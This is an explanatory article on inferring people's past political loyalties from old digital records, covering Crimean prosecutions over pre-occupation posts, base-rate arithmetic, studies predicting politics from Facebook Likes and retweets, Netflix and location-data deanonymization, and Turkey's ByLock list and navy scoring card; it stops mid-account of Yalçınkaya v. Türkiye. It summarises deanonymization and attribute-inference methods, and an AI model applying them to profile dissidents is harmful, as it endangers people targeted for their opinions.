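# Inferring people's past political loyalties from their digital histories

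## What it means to infer a past political loyalty

For the purposes of surveillance, a person's political loyalty is the allegiance that an authority or observer attributes to them based on their views, memberships or acts of dissent. Much of the evidence is now in digital histories, which include records such as posts, likes, contacts, locations and phone calls. These records often last for years, so a government can examine them later using tools that did not exist, or under laws that did not apply, when the records were made. Retroactive inference means drawing a conclusion about someone from records that are older than the method, question or rule applied to those records.

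In 2013 a lawyer in Crimea, which Ukraine then governed, shared a video of a gathering of Hizb ut-Tahrir, a Muslim organisation. According to Amnesty International, the gathering was peaceful and the organisation was legal in Ukraine. Russia, where Hizb ut-Tahrir is illegal, seized Crimea in 2014. In January 2017 a court in Simferopol, the Crimean capital, sentenced the lawyer to 10 days in detention for displaying extremist symbols. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that a court there jailed him for another five days in December 2018 over a Facebook post from 2013. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group relayed his explanation that he had posted the video and forgotten about it.

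Other Crimeans had similar trouble. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) had to monitor the peninsula from mainland Ukraine, so its counts are minimums. In its *Report on the situation of human rights* (2018), OHCHR counted at least 10 people convicted under Russian law for things they did before the occupation. Half of the sentences were for social media posts. Under Article 70 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs), an occupying power may not arrest or convict people for opinions they expressed before the occupation. Russia rejects the UN resolutions that call Crimea occupied. None of these cases needed sophisticated technology. The lawyer's post was already public in 2013, and only the law had changed by 2017.

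### Views, memberships, acts and loyalties

The Simferopol court's evidence was a shared video. People share videos because they agree with them, find them interesting, or were present at the events shown. An official who reads such a post can draw four different conclusions from it, and these are easy to confuse.

A view is something a person thinks, whether or not they ever express it, and it can change quickly. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, treats the freedom to hold an opinion as absolute and includes in it the freedom to change one's mind. Expression has weaker protection because states may restrict it, but only by law and only where necessary and proportionate.

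A membership is a tie to an organisation, and a list, a payment or a colleague's testimony can in principle settle whether it exists. An act of dissent is an event at a particular time and place, such as joining a march, signing a petition or flying a flag in the yard. Acts don't always reflect a person's views, since people go on marches with friends whose politics they don't share, and many hold a view for decades without marching for it. Loyalty is a judgement about whose side someone is on, and the authority may base it on the person's memberships, acts or views.

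Officials in Crimea have treated religious views as signs of membership in banned groups. OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in the temporarily occupied Autonomous Republic of Crimea* describes people with no declared political affiliation who favoured strict Islamic observance and were often accused of belonging to such groups. In October 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested six Crimean Tatar men as alleged members of Hizb ut-Tahrir. OHCHR found that the evidence in the bill of accusation mentioned three meetings at a mosque where the men had discussed world politics.

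The difference also affects whether anyone can check the result. To test a method of inference, researchers compare its guesses with known correct answers, called ground truth. Membership lists sometimes provide these answers, and researchers can ask people about their views, though the replies may not be honest. For loyalty, researchers usually have only the authority's own verdict, so it is very hard to show that the authority guessed wrong. The UN Human Rights Committee seems to have anticipated this problem. It rules out penalties for a person's "actual, perceived or supposed opinions", so someone the state wrongly suspects of dissent has the same protection as a dissident.

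### From a record to a punishment

Whether done by a clerk or a computer, judging a person's past loyalty involves four steps: linking a record to the person, inferring a view from it, dating that view, and acting on the result.

Tying the record to a person is simple when the post carries a full name and a photograph. It is harder when a family shares a phone or someone else has hacked the account. Linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a named person, or to that person's other accounts, is called deanonymization. One method is stylometry, which identifies an author from writing habits such as word choice, punctuation and sentence structure.

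Sometimes people state their political views outright. When they haven't, an observer has to rely on attribute inference, which means estimating an unstated trait, such as party preference, from other data about the person. This used to require either a patient reader or a purpose-built statistical model. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, now do it from ordinary online comments, as *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports for users of Reddit and Debate.org.

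A post from 2013 is evidence of its author's views in 2013, which may have changed since. Its date also determines which laws the author could have known about and obeyed when writing it. In the Crimean cases, nobody disputed that the posts were old, but the courts still applied a law that did not yet apply when they were written.

The action that follows the inference can be a fine, a lost job, a refused visa or a prison term. In Turkey after 2016, it was mass dismissal. Governments also try to watch, threaten or silence critics who live abroad, which is usually called transnational repression. The action doesn't require an accurate inference. OHCHR judged that some arrests and convictions in Crimea "seemed designed to serve as warnings to others", and a warning can frighten onlookers even if the state has picked the wrong person.

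An authority can also start with a known opponent and then look in their digital history for grounds to punish them. In early March 2018 an anarchist in Sevastopol announced a rally in favour of boycotting the Russian presidential election. A court then sentenced the anarchist to 11 days' arrest for an earlier post. The authorities already knew who the anarchist was, and the old post gave them a charge. Amnesty International took a similar view of the case against the Crimean lawyer, who defended Crimean Tatar activists in court, saying the Russian authorities targeted him because he was prominent in the human rights community. In cases like these the authorities use the digital history mainly to find pretexts, and more accurate inference would not have helped the defendant. Accuracy matters far more when a state searches everybody's records for opponents it doesn't yet know.

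### The records and why they last

The records that such a search can draw on include:

- Posts, comments and shared pictures or videos, which may state a view outright.
- Likes, follows and contact lists, which show whom and what a person pays attention to.
- Phone and location metadata. Metadata is data about a communication or account, such as who, when, where and with which app, without its content. It can place a phone at a rally or connect its owner to an organiser.
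- Writing style, which people carry from one account to the next mostly without noticing.
- Conversations with chatbots, in which people ask questions and confide opinions that they might never post.

Many old records survive simply because nobody tried to delete them. The lawyer in Crimea had forgotten that his video was there.

Deletion helps less than people tend to assume, because it usually removes only the copy the user controls. The service may keep backups. The Internet Archive and similar projects save public web pages, researchers download comments in bulk, and other users repost things or take screenshots. Phone operators hold metadata that customers cannot delete. Data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, buy location data from the makers of phone apps, and removing an app does not erase data already sold. Chatbot logs can also outlast deletion. In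 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months.

Authorities can also gain access to private accounts. OHCHR recorded an allegation that Crimean police tortured a man in March 2018 to get the passwords to his social network accounts.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

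Suppose a government tests the records of 1,000,000 people for dissent, and 10,000 of them, or 1%, are dissidents. That 1% is the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. The test correctly classifies 90% of dissidents and 90% of everyone else.

The test flags 9,000 of the 10,000 dissidents, so its recall, the share of dissidents it finds, is 90%. But it also flags a tenth of the other 990,000 people, or 99,000. The government now has a list of 108,000 names, 9,000 of them dissidents. The test's precision, the share of flagged people who are dissidents, is therefore 9,000 divided by 108,000, or about 8%.

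The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is twice their product divided by their sum, and it is low if either of them is low. Here it is about 0.15, whereas guessing at random between two groups of equal size scores about 0.5. Accuracy is misleading here because the test classifies about 90% of the population correctly, but a test that flagged nobody would classify about 99% correctly and find no dissidents.

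The table compares this test with a stricter one. It also compares it with the same test on the easier question of which of two equally large parties a person supports. In that row, "flagged" means the test assigns the person to the first party.

| Population and test | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% dissidents; right about 90% of both groups | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% | 90% | 0.15 |
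| 1% dissidents; right about 90% of dissidents and 99% of others | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Two parties of 500,000 each; right about 90% of both groups | 450,000 | 50,000 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

The stricter test eliminates nine in ten false flags, but slightly more than half of the people it flags are still not dissidents. To reach 90% precision, it would have to classify about 99.9% of non-dissidents correctly. The original test already reaches 90% precision when people are split equally between two parties.

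This is a reason to read published accuracy figures carefully. For its Reddit experiment, *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* sampled 1,000 users from a conservative forum and 1,000 from a Democratic one. A score on a sample like that measures how well a model separates the two sides, but not how many innocent people the same model would name in a hunt for a small opposition group.

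It is the base rate fallacy to take the 90% as the chance that a flagged person is a dissident, and the error grows as the trait gets rarer. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* gives the example of 100 terrorists among a million people and a test that is 99% right. The test finds 99 of the terrorists but also wrongly flags 9,999 other people, so only about 1% of the flags are correct.

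This arithmetic applied to loyalty screening well before social media. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined lie detector tests for government staff and warned that agencies might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to improve their chance of catching one threat. The council's example, reported in The Vindicator's *ARE POLYGRAPHS LYING?*, was a workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal people, so only about one in 200 people who failed would be a spy. The council was less critical of the polygraph in criminal investigations, where the examiner asks a suspect about a specific incident.

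Even a poor list can be useful, provided that somebody looks into the people on it before anything happens to them. In the worked example, a flagged person is about eight times as likely to be a dissident as a person picked at random, and investigators have 108,000 people to look into instead of a million. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* doesn't call for an end to screening for rare events, but it cites a rough estimate by the security expert Bruce Schneier that searching phone records, location data and social networks for terrorist plots could produce tens of millions of false alarms for each real threat.

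Adding more records helps less when the tests tend to make the same mistakes. If a second test, also 90% right, made its mistakes independently of the first, then running it on the 108,000 flagged people would leave 8,100 dissidents and 9,900 others. Precision would rise to 45%, though the two tests together would miss 1,900 dissidents. But someone who follows opposition pages for work, such as a journalist, probably also has opposition contacts and takes a phone to rallies, so every test makes the same mistake about that person. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) argues mathematically that alerts lose their value as evidence as correlated data accumulate, and that past a certain scale neither a stricter threshold nor a better algorithm can fix this. It also argues that unequal surveillance makes the failures worse. Surveillance was unequal in Crimea, where Crimean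 Tatars were the target of 86% of the 95 searches and raids that OHCHR documented between January 2017 and June 2018.

A government can also raise its test's precision without any technical work, by widening the definition of a dissident. If anyone who ever liked an opposition page counts, the base rate might go from 1% to 20%, and the precision of the original test would rise from 8% to 69%. This would add 190,000 people to those counted as dissidents without making the test any better.

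## 2008 to 2015: statistics on likes, contacts and word choice

Between 2008 and 2015, researchers found that digital traces with no obvious political content, such as a fondness for a toy brand or a list of rented films, give some indication of people's politics. They also found that a handful of these traces can identify one person in a dataset without names. Personality researchers call such traces behavioural residue, a term that *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* applies to browsing histories, language patterns and even the number of posts someone has written.

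### Facebook Likes

For *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had installed the Facebook application myPersonality. The volunteers shared their profiles and their Likes, which Facebook made public by default at the time.

The researchers first built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 things that users had liked, such as bands, films, brands and politicians. A cell contained 1 if the user had liked the thing and 0 otherwise. About 10 million cells contained 1, and the rest, roughly 99.7% of the table, contained 0.

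A table like this has too many columns to use directly, because the researchers knew the politics of only 9,752 users. A model with more columns than people can fit the known answers perfectly by chance and then fail on anyone new. The researchers therefore reduced the 55,814 columns to 100 components using singular-value decomposition, which finds groups of Likes that tend to occur together. Each user got a score on every component, including users who had never liked a politician.

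The last step was a regression for each trait. For a trait with two values, such as Democrat or Republican, the model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where p is the estimated probability that the user is a Democrat and C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the user's component scores. The computer chooses α and the β weights to fit the users whose answers it already has. To avoid testing the model on the same people, the researchers divided the users into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

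The model distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an area under the curve (AUC) of 85%. This means that if someone picks one Democrat and one Republican at random, the model gives the Democrat the higher Democratic score 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The political labels came from users' Facebook profiles. The researchers recorded them as "liberal" or "conservative" but reported them as parties, which isn't quite the same thing.

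The model's AUC of 0.85 corresponds to about 77% of people classified correctly, if the two groups are equal in size, their scores form bell curves of the same width, and the best cut-off score is used. The AUC is not itself the percentage classified correctly, because classifying people one at a time requires a cut-off and the AUC doesn't depend on any particular one. If a model that separated the groups this well were used with the same cut-off to search for dissidents who make up 1% of the population, only about 3% of the people it flagged would be dissidents.

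This misreading is easy to make, partly because the abstract by Kosinski and colleagues itself uses the phrase "85% of cases". *Toward Psychoinformatics*, an article about computer science in psychology, for example, describes the study as predicting political attitudes and other traits "in more than 80% of the cases".

The more lasting finding was probably that the model relied on popular, only slightly informative Likes, because few users had liked anything that stated the trait outright. Less than 5% of the users labelled as gay, for example, had liked an explicitly gay group. People who liked the Hello Kitty brand were more likely to be Democrats. Avoiding political pages therefore gives limited protection to someone who likes a lot of other things. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions, "even if incorrect", could threaten a person's freedom or life.

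### Retweets and other contacts

In 2011 Michael Conover and other researchers at Indiana University tried to predict the political alignment of Twitter users from their activity on the site before the 2010 US midterm elections. They labelled 1,000 users by hand and compared several methods. A classifier that used hashtags, the searchable labels people put in tweets, was correct for 91% of users and did better than one that used the full text. A classifier that used only who had retweeted whom was correct for 95%.

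Conover's doctoral thesis, *Digital Democracy* (2013), describes a retweet network that split into two clusters. In one, 93% of users leaned right, and in the other, 80% leaned left. Once a computer has found clusters like these, a researcher can guess the politics of the rest of the members after checking only some of them.

The network of mentions, in which a link means one user named or replied to another, didn't divide nearly as clearly. People usually retweet things they agree with, but they often reply to people they disagree with. An official who treats every contact as a sign of sympathy would therefore mistake critics who reply to a dissident for supporters.

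Contacts reveal so much mainly because of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Using contacts also avoids some problems with classifying text. A classifier that counts words can mistake a sarcastic tweet for a sincere one, and it has little political text to analyse when a user writes mostly about football. One retweet of a party activist may be more informative than such tweets. People also can't control all of this evidence, because other users decide whether to retweet them. Later researchers combined contacts with text. *Retweet-bert*, which uses retweets and users' profile descriptions, reached an average F1 score of 0.96 to 0.97 on two Twitter datasets.

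But everyone in Conover's sample had used at least one political hashtag. Most people on Twitter hadn't.

### What happened with ordinary users

Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, tested whether the high scores would hold for less political people. They criticized their field's methods and an earlier paper that Ruths had co-written. They collected three groups of American users in May 2012 and took up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user.

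The first group consisted of governors, senators and members of the House of Representatives, and the second of people whose profiles declared a party or an ideology. The third, which the researchers called "politically modest", was much harder to assemble because its members had not labelled themselves. The researchers started with 10,000 users and selected up to ten tweets per person that contained political hashtags. They included only hashtags that both parties used about equally, because choosing people who used partisan hashtags would have filled the group with users whose party was easy to identify. Five paid readers then judged each of 1,500 users, and a user entered the group if at least three readers agreed on the party.

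The classifier was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two sets of labelled examples. Its features included words, hashtags and mentions. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of always guessing the larger party.

| Group | Source of the known answers | Users | Classifier's accuracy | Always naming the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Official websites | 397 | 91% | 51% |
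| Politically active users | Their own profiles | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Ordinary users | Agreement among paid readers | 262 | 68% | 60% |

The classifier beat that simple guess by 40 percentage points for politicians and by only 8 for ordinary users. (The paper's abstract gives "barely 65%" for ordinary users, but its table of results has 68%.)

Cohen and Ruths traced the drop to vocabulary. #obama was the most common hashtag among politicians but ranked 568th among ordinary users. The topics that Republicans and Democrats wrote about overlapped by 37% among politicians and 61% among ordinary users. Word counts can't separate the two sides very well when both tweet about the same things in similar words.

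Classifiers also did badly when the researchers trained them on one group and tested them on another, with accuracy ranging from 54% to 72%. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 11% for a classifier trained on politicians and tested on ordinary users, but this doesn't match the results table. It is also hard to believe, because with only two parties to choose from, reversing the answers of a classifier that is right 11% of the time would make it 89% accurate.

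The scores in earlier work were inflated by a selection effect. Researchers need people whose politics they already know to train and test a classifier, and the easiest to find are those who announce their politics. These people also tend to tweet about politics in partisan language, which makes them easier to classify.

The other studies have the same problem. In the Facebook study, only about 17% of the volunteers had a usable political label. *Parsimonious data*, a Danish study of Likes and voting, began with 1,216 respondents who had shared their Facebook IDs and kept the 659 who had liked political actors and would vote for a party in parliament. We can't learn much from either result about people who never mention politics online.

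The 68% for ordinary users may be too low, because paid readers who saw ten tweets must have mislabeled some users, and a classifier that got those users right would have been marked wrong. Or it may be too high, because even this group was unusually political, making up only about 3% of the 10,000 users the researchers started with. Cohen and Ruths thought it virtually impossible at the time to get good labels for people who never expressed a political view. They suggested that contacts might work better than words for quiet users, but didn't test this.

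### Netflix ratings and rare films

All these studies began with accounts that researchers could already tell apart. Other researchers asked whether removing names from a dataset would protect the people in it. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* had already given reason to doubt this, estimating that the combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth was probably unique for 87% of Americans.

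In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. It removed the subscribers' names but kept the dates of the ratings, which ran from 1999 to 2005. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed how someone who knew a little about a subscriber's taste in films could find that subscriber's record.

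Their method compares what the searcher knows about the target with every record in the dataset and gives each record a score. A record scores higher the more closely its ratings and dates match, and the right one can still score highest if a few of the searcher's facts are wrong. Rare films count for more, because knowing that the target has seen a blockbuster rules out very few records. The weight of a film is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a match on a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as a match on one with 100,000. The program reports no match unless the best record scores well above the second best. This matters because Netflix had published the ratings of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the target may not be in the dataset.

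Narayanan and Shmatikov first tested this by taking facts from the records themselves and adding errors. They could single out 99% of records using eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates that could be off by two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of records.

The researchers then tested their program on the public reviews of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a film website, looking for the same people in the Netflix data. It found two apparent matches. For these two users, the best match scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best, while for nearly all the others the gap was no more than 2. The researchers had no way to confirm the matches, although gaps this large are very unlikely to be accidental. The sample was also too small to show what share of IMDb users the program could identify.

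One of the two people had given strong ratings to *Fahrenheit 9/11*, a documentary critical of President George W. Bush, and to a film about the left-wing writer Noam Chomsky. The researchers wrote that they could "immediately find his political orientation" from these ratings. The evidence for this inference is much weaker than the evidence for the match, because people can dislike a film whose politics they share and nobody asked the subscriber about his views.

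The study matters for retroactive inference because the subscribers had rated the films years before anyone published the data or the method. Narayanan and Shmatikov also pointed out that once someone has linked a person to an old list of films, a new pseudonymous account that mentions several of those films may lead back to the same person. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, recorded that Netflix cancelled a second competition after a lawsuit and concerns from the Federal Trade Commission. Researchers in 2026 still used the matching method as a baseline for newer systems.

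### Four points in place and time

Phone records were at least as distinctive as film ratings. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of location data from 1.5 million people, recorded by hour and nearest antenna. Four of these records were enough to single out 95% of the people.

A simplified calculation shows why so few points are needed. Suppose one person in 100 shares any given point with the target, and the points are independent. In a group of 1.5 million, about 15,000 people share the first point, 150 share the first two, one or two share three, and probably nobody shares all four. Real points aren't independent, because neighbours and colleagues tend to be in the same places at the same times. The real numbers therefore fall more slowly.

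Making data less precise only partly protects people from being identified. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) found that four purchases, each with a shop and a day, were enough to single out 90% of 1.1 million credit card users. They then blurred the data by grouping shops into clusters of 350 and dates into 15-day periods. With a rough price for each purchase, four purchases in the blurred data identified fewer than 15% of people, but ten identified more than 80%.

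Large datasets don't protect people much either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* found that three points singled out 98% of people in a phone dataset of 100,000 and 93% in one of a million. The share varies by place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, and that adding more points never raised this share much above 80%. Many phone users there made few calls and so left fewer traces to match.

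To put a name to a unique record in the dataset, someone still has to know from another source, such as a dated photograph or a public post, that a particular person was at those places. They can then see the rest of that person's record, including any evening the phone was near a demonstration. A phone company that registers its customers by name doesn't need to do this matching, and neither does a government that obtains its files.

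### What inference seemed to require

The successful methods of these years all started with structured data, either a table of Likes, ratings or locations or a network of contacts. When researchers used text, they first reduced it to counts of words and hashtags, which lost most of the meaning. They also needed a lot of text. *Inferring User Political Preferences from Streaming Communications* (2014) observed that existing models assumed thousands of messages per user, although most people post only occasionally.

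Inferring someone's politics also required labelled examples. Kosinski and colleagues expected their approach to extend to other traits "given appropriate training data", but Cohen and Ruths had shown that labelling even a few hundred ordinary users took a lot of work. Since a classifier trained on politicians worked poorly on their own voters, there was little reason to expect one trained on American Democrats to recognise a dissident in another country or decade. Stylometry, which scholars had applied to disputed texts long before computers, also needed writing samples from each candidate author.

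Most of this work required specialists to choose the features, fit the model and judge whether the accuracy figure was meaningful. Matching records as Narayanan and Shmatikov did required no training examples, but it required someone who could design the scoring and obtain two overlapping datasets. An official without such help could still read suspects' old posts and form an opinion, but only one suspect at a time.

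## 2016 to 2023: mass purges based on phone records and scores

Governments that wanted to punish large numbers of people in these years used the methods they already had rather than waiting for better classifiers, and could do most of this without reading anything the suspects had written. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkish prosecutors charged people whose phones had connected to a particular messaging server, and the Turkish navy scored officers with a spreadsheet. In Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, police used a platform that flagged residents for things like having WhatsApp on their phones.

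### ByLock and the Gülen movement

The Gülen movement developed in Turkey from the 1960s around the preacher Fethullah Gülen. It ran schools, tutoring centres and businesses, and many people thought of it as a religious group. In 2008 Turkey's highest criminal appeal court, the Court of Cassation, upheld Gülen's acquittal on a charge of leading a terrorist organisation. The government fell out with the movement in December 2013 over corruption investigations that implicated Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, and his circle. On 15 July 2016 part of the military tried to seize power, and more than 250 people died. The government blamed the movement, which it calls FETÖ/PDY. Gülen, who lived in the United States until his death in 2024, denied ordering the coup attempt.

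One decree that September dismissed 50,875 civil servants, and the total under emergency decrees eventually reached 125,678. The authorities needed a way to identify members of a movement that had kept no public membership list, and they thought they could use ByLock to do it.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), ByLock was a free messaging app that anyone could download from early 2014 to early 2016. It encrypted messages, deleted them from phones automatically and asked for no name, phone number or email address. Two people could talk only after exchanging user codes. In early 2016 Turkey's intelligence agency, the MİT, gained access to the app's main server, in Lithuania, and took its data. The server held 215,092 registrations but no verified identities, so officials had to work out who the users were.

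Officials began with nine internet addresses that the server had used. Turkish phone and internet companies log the addresses their customers connect to, so officials searched these logs for the nine and matched each connection to the customer who held the phone line or broadband account. This method found only people who had connected without a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's own address, or whose VPN had briefly dropped out. An updated list in March 2017 covered 129,862 users.

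A log entry of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because phone companies often give many customers the same public IP address at once, the account holder may not be the person using the phone, and a phone can contact a server without its owner knowing. The evidence was stronger when officials could also find the person's user number in the server's own data.

### From an app to a membership

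In Turkey, membership of an armed terrorist organisation carries five to ten years in prison, but sympathy with one isn't a crime. To prove membership, the prosecution has to show that the defendant was part of the organisation's hierarchy, through continuous, varied and intense activity, and knew and shared its violent aims.

In 2017, the Court of Cassation decided how judges should treat ByLock, in a case against two judges. They had used the app, but they had also ordered the release of 63 suspects, on what the court found to be a coded instruction from Gülen. The court held that ByLock was exclusively for the organisation's members, and that using it was evidence of a link to the organisation if technical data proved that the person had joined the network on the organisation's instructions and used it for secrecy. The dates and number of connections to the network were enough, and the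 messages mattered mainly for establishing the person's rank. Courts across the country then treated use of the app as sufficient proof of membership.

There was real evidence of a link between the app and the movement. The MİT reported that it had decrypted about 15 million of the 17 million messages it recovered and that almost all of them concerned the movement's business. Police identified 53 of the first 100 users, who included Gülen's private secretary and 15 former police intelligence officers. In 2021 the holder of ByLock's licence told police that he had realised, with hindsight, that an acquaintance had built it for the movement. (He was in custody at the time and hoping for a lighter sentence.)

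Defence experts replied that other apps also had encryption and self-deleting messages, and that case files contained many ByLock conversations unrelated to the movement. The police statistics were also less conclusive than they seemed. Of 8,723 people charged with belonging to the movement's secret network in law enforcement, 5,922, or 68%, had used ByLock. That figure doesn't show what share of ByLock users were members, and some suspects may have faced charges because they had used the app.

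Cohen and Ruths had found with tweets that what holds for the most committed people may not hold for everyone else, and the same problem arises here. The senior figures who used ByLock in its early days were easy to connect to the movement. But statements from other suspects indicated that ByLock later spread to the lower levels, and the Court of Cassation itself accepted that people in the movement's two outermost layers might not have known of any violent aim.

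The number of people Turkey prosecuted over ByLock is unclear. The authorities identified around 100,000 users. When the European Court of Human Rights asked how many ByLock cases were still pending, the government replied that it couldn't tell from its statistics. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey has investigated over 1.6 million for terrorism since 2016 coup attempt* gives a much larger number, but it covers terrorism investigations of every kind and comes from a group that campaigns against the crackdown.

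### The hidden redirects

Some of the people on the list had never used ByLock. Forensic examiners investigated the cases of defendants who denied using it and traced the connections to other apps on their phones, including a music player and prayer-time apps. CBC News reported in January 2018 that a line of code in these apps opened a connection to ByLock in an invisible window one pixel wide and one pixel high. The phone company's log then recorded a visit to the ByLock server.

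The Turkish authorities called this trap Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain") and said the movement had set it to hide its real users among innocent people. On 28 December 2017 they removed 11,480 people from the list. Some had already lost their jobs or spent months in jail. Experts commissioned by the authorities later reported that the redirected connections could be told apart from ordinary ones in the logs, so checking the logs more closely at the start might have spared these people.

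If the list still had about 130,000 names, roughly 9% of them were wrong for this reason alone. That error rate would be tolerable for a list of people to investigate, but Turkish police and prosecutors used the list to arrest people. The 9% also excludes any users of the app who were not members of the movement.

### The FETÖ-Meter

The armed forces wanted to find secret supporters who might have left no obvious trace. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021), a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes the FETÖ-Meter, an Excel-based scoring system the navy used for this purpose. Its designer, Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, called it a "decision support program". A special unit in the navy's personnel department began running it in September 2016.

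The unit collected data from 16 ministries and 25 other public institutions. The data included 19 million lines of banking data and the call and internet records of about a million mobile numbers. Turkey's state news agency reported that the system had profiled at least 810,000 people. Yaycı said the data was easy to get because a written request was enough.

The score card assigned points to each fact about an officer. A journalist published it in 2018, and Yaycı confirmed that it was genuine. The table compares how the card treated some facts about an officer with how it treated the same facts about the officer's relatives, including distant ones.

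| Fact in the records | Points if true of the officer | Points if true of a relative |
|---|---|---|
| Used or downloaded ByLock | 4.000 | 0.500 to 2.000 |
| Gave money to an organisation later closed by decree | 3.000 | 0.300 to 2.400 |
| Belonged to a union or association later closed by decree | 2.000 | 0.150 to 2.000 |
| Had an account at Bank Asya, a bank linked to the movement | 0.050 to 2.000 | 0.001 to 1.000 |

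A score below 1 meant monitoring, and a score from 1 to just under 2 meant a thorough investigation. From 2, the navy could suspend or dismiss the officer, and at 3 it normally dismissed them. Having a relative who had lost a public job by decree added up to 2.5 points, which could be enough on its own to get an officer dismissed. The donations and memberships on the card had generally been legal at the time, because the state closed the organisations only afterwards.

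Many of the other criteria were ordinary events in a successful career or a private life. Officers received points for good grades, early promotion, a NATO posting, a language course, a divorce in 2015 or 2016, or a marriage after a very short engagement. Suppose an officer with no known connection to the movement had excellent evaluations (0.6), an early promotion (0.3), a high graduation grade (0.2), a posting abroad (0.3), a holiday planned before the coup (0.2) and uneven results in language exams (1.5). If the points are simply added and each is at its maximum, the total is 3.1, enough for the officer to be removed.

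The reasoning was presumably that the movement had helped its own people into good schools and postings. Even if it had, plenty of officers must have got there on merit, and the card gave them the same points. Nobody seems to have tested the weights against officers whose loyalties were known, so the system's precision and recall are unknown. The journalist who published the card wrote that scoring zero was almost impossible, and that people who did came under investigation anyway.

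The system's existence, criteria and score bands are well documented, since much of the information comes from its designer and the state news agency. Its effect is less certain. Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten former naval officers, all of whom had left the country and denied any link to the movement. They attribute all 20,311 military dismissals after the coup to the FETÖ-Meter, but also mention that the land forces had a different system. Statewatch's *Turquía* (2021), the press release for the same report, gives a lower figure of more than 13,000. The Turkish government did not respond to a request for comment from Byline Times for *Outside the system* (2021).

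Documents support some of the interviewees' accounts. One officer showed Turkut and Yıldız a dismissal paper that cited high service grades, international missions and a "suspicious marriage process". The report can't independently confirm others, such as two interviewees' claim that having a disabled child counted against an officer.

Dismissed public servants could eventually apply to a special commission. By May 2021 it had decided 115,130 cases and found for the applicant in 14,072, or about 12%. It rejected the applications of all ten officers interviewed. The 12% figure isn't a reliable measure of how many dismissals were mistaken, because human rights lawyers have questioned the commission's independence and criteria.

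### Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye

A schoolteacher from Kayseri brought the case that tested the ByLock convictions at the European Court of Human Rights. He lost his job in July 2016, and police arrested him in September after listing him as a ByLock user. He said he had never heard of the app. At the first hearing of his trial, in March 2017, a Turkish court convicted him of membership of an armed terrorist organisation and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison.

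The main evidence was that his phone line had connected to ByLock. An expert counted 380 connections on six dates, made with a handset that police did not find on him or in his home. Police had also classed him as an "orange" user without explaining what the colour meant. The supporting evidence was a deposit of about €1,020 at Bank Asya in 2014, his membership of a teachers' union and an educational association, and an anonymous call to the police.

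The courts convicted him without seeing any of the account's messages. In October 2020, nearly two years after he lost his last criminal appeal, police produced a report on the account's contents. It had sent one message, a greeting that gave his name, and received one greeting in reply. It had also received group emails that praised the movement, encouraged fundraising or criticised the government. The outgoing greeting was dated June 2015, although police had earlier dated the first connection they could identify to October 2015.

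The teacher relied mainly on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids convicting people for something that was not a crime when they did it. Governments can't suspend this rule even in an emergency. It also bars judges from stretching an existing offence in a way the defendant could not have foreseen, and from finding someone guilty without some mental link to the offence.

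Unlike the law in the Crimean cases, Turkey's statute was already in force when the teacher allegedly used ByLock. The first final judgment that the movement was terrorist (March 2017) and the Court of Cassation's view of what using the app proved both came later.

The Turkish government argued that people could be guilty of belonging to a terrorist organisation before any court had declared it one, since otherwise its founders would escape punishment. It said that the movement's illegal aims had been public knowledge since the end of 2013 and that an educated man must have known about them. It also argued that the teacher's crime was membership, that ByLock was only the evidence for it, and that nobody needs to foresee what evidence a prosecutor might use. The government added that outsiders could not have used the app, and that secret organisations often make their messages impossible to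 recover.

The judges accepted much of this. They agreed that a person could be liable for membership before a court had ruled on the organisation, that ByLock was not an ordinary commercial app, and that using it might suggest some connection with the movement. They also found insufficient reason to doubt the data showing that the teacher had used it, because the server's records matched his phone company's.

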